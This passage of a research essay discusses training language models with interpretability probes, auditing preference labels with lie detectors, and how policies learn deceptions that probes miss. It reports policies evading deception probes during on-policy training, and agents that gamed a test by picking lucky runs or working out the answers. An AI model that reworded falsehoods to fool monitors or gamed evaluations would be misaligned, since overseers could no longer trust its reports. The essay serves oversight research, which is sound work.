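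Much of this reduction didn't depend on training. The untrained Gemma already achieved a 31% reduction with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted. Only the remaining 27 points come from using probes as the reward, and they include a small gain from choosing the best of 32 attempts when the finished system ran.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether a probe can find something that a prompted judge misses. The researchers had the untrained Gemma make 256 attempts at each flagged claim. When the probes chose among the attempts, 34% of the false claims were properly fixed or retracted, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own attempts. An earlier policy trained on Gemma's ratings made more false claims than it had before that training. But the probes had learned from more than 600,000 attempts that Gemini had graded with the help of web search, and Gemma had no such training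 as a judge.

Cost is a stronger argument for the probes. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, while with Gemini as the judge, the web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

#### Checks for exploitation

The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its false claims simply by saying less. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within a point of the original model's, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

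Inserting corrections sometimes went wrong. In about 3% of answers, the policy retracted something central and then couldn't continue sensibly. In one answer, it wrote that it had never heard of the real court case it was describing, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model stood by the claim roughly 30% to 45% of the time, while the trained policy almost never did. This is probably because the reward scheme gave points only for corrections and retractions. The harm was limited because the monitor raised only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it.

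Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently would not show up in the score. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce that risk.

The gain may also depend on when training stops. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used the same kind of reward, from a frozen copy of the original model, to make models less harmful. With longer training, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These still received low harmfulness scores, but few users would want them.

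#### A rough estimate from fixed examples

Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma to imitate the attempts they had used to build the correction and retraction probes. This is the closest they came to testing what a fixed dataset can achieve without fresh scores from a probe. The last column applies the recovered-share formula, with the untrained model in place of one trained on raw labels:

| Reduction in false claims | Untrained | Fine-tuned on fixed examples | Trained on probe scores | Share |
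|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections inserted into the answer | 31% | 39% | 57% | 32% |
| Corrections kept separate | 6% | 10% | 31% | 13% |

The first row has 57% rather than 58% because the policy trained on probe scores made one attempt per flagged claim here. Before any correction, the fine-tuned model made as many false claims as the original, so it had none of the ten-point improvement found in the policy's own writing.

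These shares probably understate how much of the benefit an audit could keep. Fine-tuning imitates examples, whereas preference training also learns from the worse response in each pair. Only 15% of the attempted corrections in the data had succeeded, and the researchers describe training on all of it. They also evaluated only one run. Still, training on fixed examples worked much less well than training with fresh scores, even though both drew on the same data.

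### When a model overrules its labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far a model's own judgements can make up for poor labels. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. On their measure, 0 means the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

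On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the larger models learned to copy some of their teachers' mistakes and usually recovered about 10% of the gap, rarely more than 20%.

An extra training term pushed the larger model toward its own confident predictions, even when they differed from the labels, which works like an automatic audit. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the ChatGPT comparisons, the best combination of methods reached 30% to 40%, but it included stopping training at the ideal moment, and finding that moment requires correct labels.

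One of their results is a reason to keep even poor labels. A linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model's activations and 78% accurate after the model had been trained on the weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract. An auditor might therefore get a better probe by first training the model on the raw comparisons and then fitting the probe to a small trusted set.

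#### Training without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses no human labels. Its algorithm starts by labeling a few examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the other examples' labels, and fixes contradictions, such as one label ranking A above B and another ranking B above A. It keeps a new label if the whole set becomes more predictable and consistent, and occasionally keeps one that makes the set worse, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

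On Alpaca, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained on the algorithm's labels agreed with the majority of four raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from single human raters. The researchers then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model built from the algorithm's labels and the other using one built from Anthropic's human labels. The two did equally well on average. The one using the algorithm's labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code, as judged by another of Anthropic's reward models.

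The method relies on the model's output probabilities, not on a probe. A probe trained without labels agreed with the Alpaca raters only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also built a task they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's standard for good poems favors mentioning the sun. So human labels can be replaced when they express a standard the model already has, but not when they are the only record of what someone wants.

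#### Using internals to correct weak labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. A model with half a billion parameters labelled comparisons from chat datasets, and a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on those labels. Two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days.

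Three of the agents' methods resemble label audits:

| How the method treats the weak labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Gives them more weight when a probe trained without labels agrees | 93% |
| Combines them with the larger model's own preferences to estimate the right label | 78% |
| Keeps the half that best fit the larger model's internal representations | 75% |

Most of the hand-tuned methods had recovered about 20%. If unaudited labels also recover about 20%, the audits achieved roughly 69% to 91% of the gain correct labels would have added. If an internal reward judges no better than correct labels, auditing would capture at least that share of its benefit.

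These figures are unreliable for several reasons. The first method also combined 16 models and included a second stage of training, so the probe may account for only part of the gain. The agents could submit predictions to the test as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky runs or work out the answers. When the researchers tried the second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The scores also measure how well a model picks the better response, and nobody trained a policy on the results.

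### The argument premise by premise

Anyone who believes that auditing keeps most of the benefit of internal rewards must assume that those rewards bring a benefit worth keeping. The 27 points in Goodfire's experiment support this assumption, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) extends the approach to safety and honesty. However, a developer might get much of the same improvement by using the probes only as a monitor, as the untrained Gemma's 31% shows.

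The argument also depends on the probe measuring the right thing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompts that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Adding a note that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. A probe with these faults would flag labels as errors because they were conservative, or because they differed from its output on a matter of taste.

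A bad probe would also damage an internal reward, so this objection applies to both uses. With an audit, though, people can read a sample of the flagged comparisons before any training and may notice the problem.

Auditing also captures most of the benefit only if most of the harm comes from pairs in the wrong order. Systematic errors make this plausible. Training tolerates random errors fairly well, but correcting 1,000 arena votes against refusals greatly changed a reward model's safety score. However, a policy can state falsehoods for reasons unrelated to rater error. If both responses in a pair contain made-up facts, no ordering of the two will teach the policy to retract them. Goodfire's policy learned to retract them through its own attempts rather than from anyone's preferences.

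The reward model must then generalize from the corrected labels to new responses. In the lie-detector variant without expert review, the probe's flags reached the policy only through a reward model, yet the resulting policies were mostly honest when the probe was sensitive. This is encouraging, but the test questions closely resembled the training data. The results on coverage suggest that the reward model might not have learned enough to handle less familiar questions. Developers could reduce this problem by regularly collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and auditing those too, but they would need new labels each time.

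Finally, auditing captures most of the benefit only if individual claims and the size of differences matter little. That is reasonable for a behaviour such as refusing a request, where one judgement covers the whole response, but much less so for answers with 60 checkable claims. An audit might therefore keep most of the benefit for refusals or flattery but much less of it for factual accuracy in long answers.

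#### What the labels contain that a probe does not

Defenders of auditing can reply that human labels record preferences that probes for truth or harm don't measure. A rater might prefer the Everest answer that is kinder to a confused child, or shorter, though both answers are correct. A policy trained only on a truth probe would learn nothing from that choice. Prasad and colleagues had this problem and had to add separate checks for readability and relevance.

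The reply is a good reason to keep the human labels, but it doesn't show that an audit is the best way to use the probe. A developer could train a reward model on the labels and add the probe's score to its output. The policy would then learn about tone from the raters and about individual claims from the probe. If the labels were also audited, this combination would have all the benefits of an audit as well as the other three benefits. Its disadvantage is that the policy would again be training on the probe's score.

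## Whether auditing lowers the risk of training against the detector

A policy that trains on a probe's score can raise the score by no longer stating falsehoods, or by rewording them so that the probe scores them as true. Researchers have observed this rewording when they put deception probes in the reward. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Taufeeque and colleagues prevented it in a 2026 study with a strong enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe's score.

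How much an audit lowers this risk depends on what happens between the audit and the finished policy.

### How pressure reaches the detector

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with two existing responses each, and one response in 1,000 is a falsehood that the probe misses. If the probe supplies the reward and the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, the probe scores 160,000 new responses and misses about 160 falsehoods. Each of these gets a high score, so training makes similar responses more likely.

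In an audit, the probe scores the 20,000 existing responses once and misses about 20 falsehoods. If raters preferred 15 of them, a reward model would have to learn which falsehoods the probe misses from 15 wrong labels among 10,000. It probably couldn't, since Cundy and Gleave's reward model recognised almost none of the few lies that a very sensitive probe missed. If the probe misses a common kind of falsehood, many more wrong labels remain, so the reward model can learn to favour that kind and train the policy to produce it.

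| | Internal reward | Audit, then reward model | Audit, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector scores | Every new response | Existing responses, once | Existing responses, once |
| What the policy trains on | The detector's scores | The reward model's scores | The audited labels |
| How a gap reaches the policy | Missed falsehoods get high scores | The reward model learns the gap and rewards new responses that fit it | Some chosen responses are missed falsehoods |
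| Whether the policy can search for gaps | Yes | Only for those the reward model has learned | No |

In one respect, auditing is worse than training directly against the probe. A truth probe gives a falsehood it misses about the same score as a true answer, so a policy trained only on that probe gains little by lying unless the truth is harder to write. Audited labels still contain the raters' mistakes wherever the probe missed a falsehood, and a reward model that learns these mistakes may score such falsehoods above the truth. An audit gives the policy fewer chances to find falsehoods the probe misses, but it can increase the reward for producing them.

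### Four cases

#### DPO on a fixed dataset

The argument for auditing is strongest when the policy can't try out new wordings and learn which ones score well, as in DPO. Cundy and Gleave's DPO policies stayed mostly truthful when the detector had a realistic true positive rate.

Their lies also remained fairly easy for the probe to detect. Cundy and Gleave examined a DPO policy trained on labels from a probe with a true positive rate of about 80%. Its responses had clearly higher suspicion scores than the truthful responses in the dataset, which is further evidence that the policy had not learned to lie in ways that evade the probe. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies, but it would also have flagged many of the truthful responses, which made up about 85% of the policy's output.

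So the policy can still learn bad behaviour from the errors the audit missed, but it is less likely to make the probe unreliable as a monitor.

#### On-policy training with a reward model

Auditing gives much less protection when the policy writes new responses during training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, policies trained with GRPO exploited the gaps in less sensitive probes.

Developers may still be able to detect some of the deception by policies that evaded the probe this way. In the most deceptive example, nearly all the responses scored just low enough to avoid a flag at the training threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful responses. A lower threshold could have caught those, with more false alarms. The scores probably stayed near the threshold because the labels depended only on whether the probe had flagged a response, so the policy gained nothing by lowering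 them further. An internal reward based on the probe's exact score would have continued to favor lower scores.

When the detector's true positive rate was at least 90%, Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger models produced fewer undetected lies after on-policy training than before.

Replacing an internal reward with a reward model also doesn't fully remove probes from training. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that a typical reward model is basically a probe on a language model's last layer. Developers have trained policies against such models for years without obvious damage to interpretability tools.

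A reward model can be easier to exploit than a simple probe in some ways. Prasad and colleagues argue that a large reward model can fit limited data with many rules, some of which fail on new responses, while a small probe has fewer rules to choose from. An audit may therefore protect the detector while the policy can still exploit the reward model's mistakes.

#### Repeated audits of the policy's responses

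Auditing comparisons of the policy's latest responses helps the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. The policy still never receives the probe's score, but each round of auditing lets it adapt further to the probe's flags.

Suppose a policy starts by lying in 20% of its responses and the probe catches nine in ten of the lies. Each round of training then halves the lies that the probe catches and increases the ones it misses by half:

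| Rounds completed | Flagged lies, share of responses | Missed lies, share of responses | All lies | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 2% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 9% | 3% | 12% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 15% | 16% | 4% |

The policy still lies nearly as often as it did at the start, but the probe misses almost all of the lies, so a developer who counted only flags would think that lying had almost stopped.

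These rates are invented. The lie-detector experiments audited the data only once, so they can't show how quickly a real policy would adapt. But with enough rounds, auditing starts to resemble an internal reward with slow updates, and there is much less reason to think it is safer.

#### Choosing the detector with the best results

A developer might audit the same data with several detectors, train a policy on each audited version and keep the policy that scores best. This selection puts much less pressure on the detector than training against it does. Choosing one of 16 policies conveys at most four bits of information, while a training run uses many thousands of scored responses.

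The choice can still go wrong if the final test misses the same lies as one of the detectors. Suppose each audit has a 10% chance of producing a policy whose lies the test misses, and such policies get the highest scores because their lies are appealing. A developer who tries one detector has a 10% risk of choosing such a policy, and the risk rises to 41% with five detectors and 88% with 20. If the developer instead accepted the first policy to reach a set standard, and all the honest policies reached it, the risk would stay at 10%.

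Developers can still compare detectors. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a detector of misalignment could help researchers find remedies by iterating, or even training, against it, and that more robust detectors are more useful for this. Trusted labels are a safer basis for choosing between audits than another probe's output, provided the developer doesn't use the same labels too often.

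### Frozen and current models

When a probe reads a frozen earlier model, as Prasad and colleagues' reward probes did, the policy can change the score only by changing its text. If the probe reads the policy itself, training can also change how the policy represents a falsehood, so the score may improve while the text stays false.

The choice matters for internal rewards and for repeated audits. It doesn't arise in a single audit, which happens before the policy starts training on the labels.

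After training, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the policy's own activations and used them to pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. The attempts picked this way succeeded about as often as those picked with the frozen copy. So the training had not made the probes useless on the policy itself, although Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimization might change this.

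Hollinsworth and colleagues also normally ran their probe on the original model. To check whether they had missed anything as a result, they refitted the probe on the trained policy's activations. The rates of undetected deception hardly changed.

One weakness of a frozen model is that it processes the policy's lie as someone else's text. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a model's activations may differ depending on whether it is choosing to lie or reproducing an existing lie, so a probe for the intention to deceive might need the policy's own activations. This matters less for a probe for false claims, since "100 °C" is wrong regardless of who wrote it.

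Developers could also keep refitting the probe as the policy changes, which would restore some of the accuracy lost in the invented example above. But the Google DeepMind researcher's essay treats frequent refitting, such as every 100 training steps, as more worrying than training against a frozen probe. Frequent refitting would probably make the training more effective, but it might produce a model whose representations no probe can easily read. After training against a frozen probe, the developer can probably still fit a new one.

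One reader objected that if refitting has worked so far, doing it again should be no riskier than before. The essay's author replied that every refit adds pressure on the model to become hard to probe. Even if the reader is right, the total risk grows with each refit. If each one has a 5% chance of leaving the model unreadable, the total risk is 23% after five refits and 64% after 20. This favours auditing in a few large rounds over refitting a reward probe throughout training.

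### The debate over using internals in training

#### Using them as rewards

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) argues that developers have too little control over what a model learns. They train it, test it and adjust the data, often without knowing what it learned from each example. In Goodfire's illustration, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate speech gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to keep the arithmetic skill and discard the pirate speech. A label audit can't separate the two if the chosen response contains both.

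Some goals may also be easier to specify from activations than from behaviour. The Google DeepMind researcher gives the example of whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being trained or observed. A rater can't determine this by reading a polite, correct answer.

The researcher also sees no reason in principle to treat internals as off limits, because all training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want. Training tends to find the easiest way to raise a score, so a probe can be useful even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well.

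That condition seems to have held for Prasad and colleagues' policy, which learned to correct its claims. It may not hold when raters reward persuasive lies, because fooling the probe can then increase the policy's reward.

#### Using them only for audits

Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probe only for labelling, to avoid the evasion that others had seen when probes were part of the reward. There are good practical reasons to do this. Developers can measure the detector's accuracy on the data they will use, ask people to read a sample of the flags, and undo a bad audit before it affects any policy. An audit also requires no changes to the training software. The Google DeepMind researcher expects such changes to be painful at a frontier company, though another participant in the discussion estimated a few days' work.

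Cundy and Gleave are more cautious about their own method. They point out that the highest-scoring policy is still one that tells undetected lies, and they consider it generally unwise to put optimization pressure on monitoring measures. They studied it partly because they expect developers to adopt something similar to save money.

A company may start training against a detector without deciding to. Cundy and Gleave note that giving raters an alarm based on a probe amounts to training against the probe. A company that adds a "possible deception" warning to its labelling software has begun to train on the detector's output.

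#### Keeping them out of training

The argument for keeping internals out of training is that developers need a detector that training has not affected. One critic of the Google DeepMind researcher's essay describes three levels of evidence. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning. If that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. But if they train against the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have no deeper evidence to check. The critic also expects companies to use any technique that seems to work until someone proves that it hides problems.

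Developers can also rely less on models' written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

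The Google DeepMind researcher replies that nobody has yet shown that interpretability works well as a final test. The researcher does not trust any existing lie detector, but points out that "internals" covers many tools. If training spoils linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and so may models that answer questions about another model's activations.

Applied strictly, this position would rule out audits too, since an audit also lets the detector influence the policy. That seems too strict for a single audit followed by DPO, where the policy has little opportunity to adapt to the detector. The argument is much stronger for keeping at least one good detector out of every stage of training, including labelling.

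### Safeguards

#### A second detector

Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring to check whether a policy has adapted to the detector used for labelling. Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that take little compute in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for tests before release. The slower tools could include AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. Goodfire acknowledges that many interpretability tools are built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so they may fail together. It also says that any such scheme would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

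The overlap between the two detectors' mistakes matters more than the second detector's overall accuracy. Suppose each detector catches 90 of 100 lies. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches nine of the ten lies that the first misses. If they share eight of those ten mistakes, it catches only two. Once a policy has adapted to the first detector, nearly all its lies will resemble the ten that the first detector missed. The second detector, which caught 90% of lies before the policy adapted, could then catch just 20%.

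Developers can estimate how often both detectors miss the same lies before training by running them on known lies, but they need many examples. If the first detector catches 90% of 300 lies, only 30 are left for testing the second. Developers could also train a small model against one detector and measure how much worse the other becomes.

Prasad and colleagues' experiment partly tested a separate detector, since their monitor's score was not part of the reward. On the trained policy, the monitor flagged 56% to 61% of the false claims, and 85% to 88% of its flags were correct. It was still useful, but these figures alone don't show whether training had weakened it.

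#### Trusted labels held back

Experts can check a random sample of the finished policy's responses without knowing which ones the probe flagged. If 5% of the responses are lies, a sample of 400 should contain about 20. Suppose the probe caught 90% of lies before training but now catches only 10 of those 20. The estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the drop is much too large to be due to chance.

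Developers must keep these labels out of the probe's training data. They also shouldn't use them to set its threshold or choose between detectors, because each use makes the labels a less independent test. If they need trusted labels for those purposes, they should buy a separate set.

Checking the distribution of the probe's scores, and not only the number of flags, also helps. Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy produced almost no flags at the training threshold, but its scores looked unlike those of either the truthful or the deceptive responses in the dataset. A developer could notice such a change before paying experts to investigate.

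#### Limits on rounds

Developers who plan repeated audits can decide in advance when to stop, for example when the true positive rate falls below the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend. In the invented example, trusted labels would have shown a rate of 75% after the first round, when the policy was still lying less than before. The developer could then refit the probe and accept the risk of doing so, or send more of the next round's responses to experts without using the probe to choose them.
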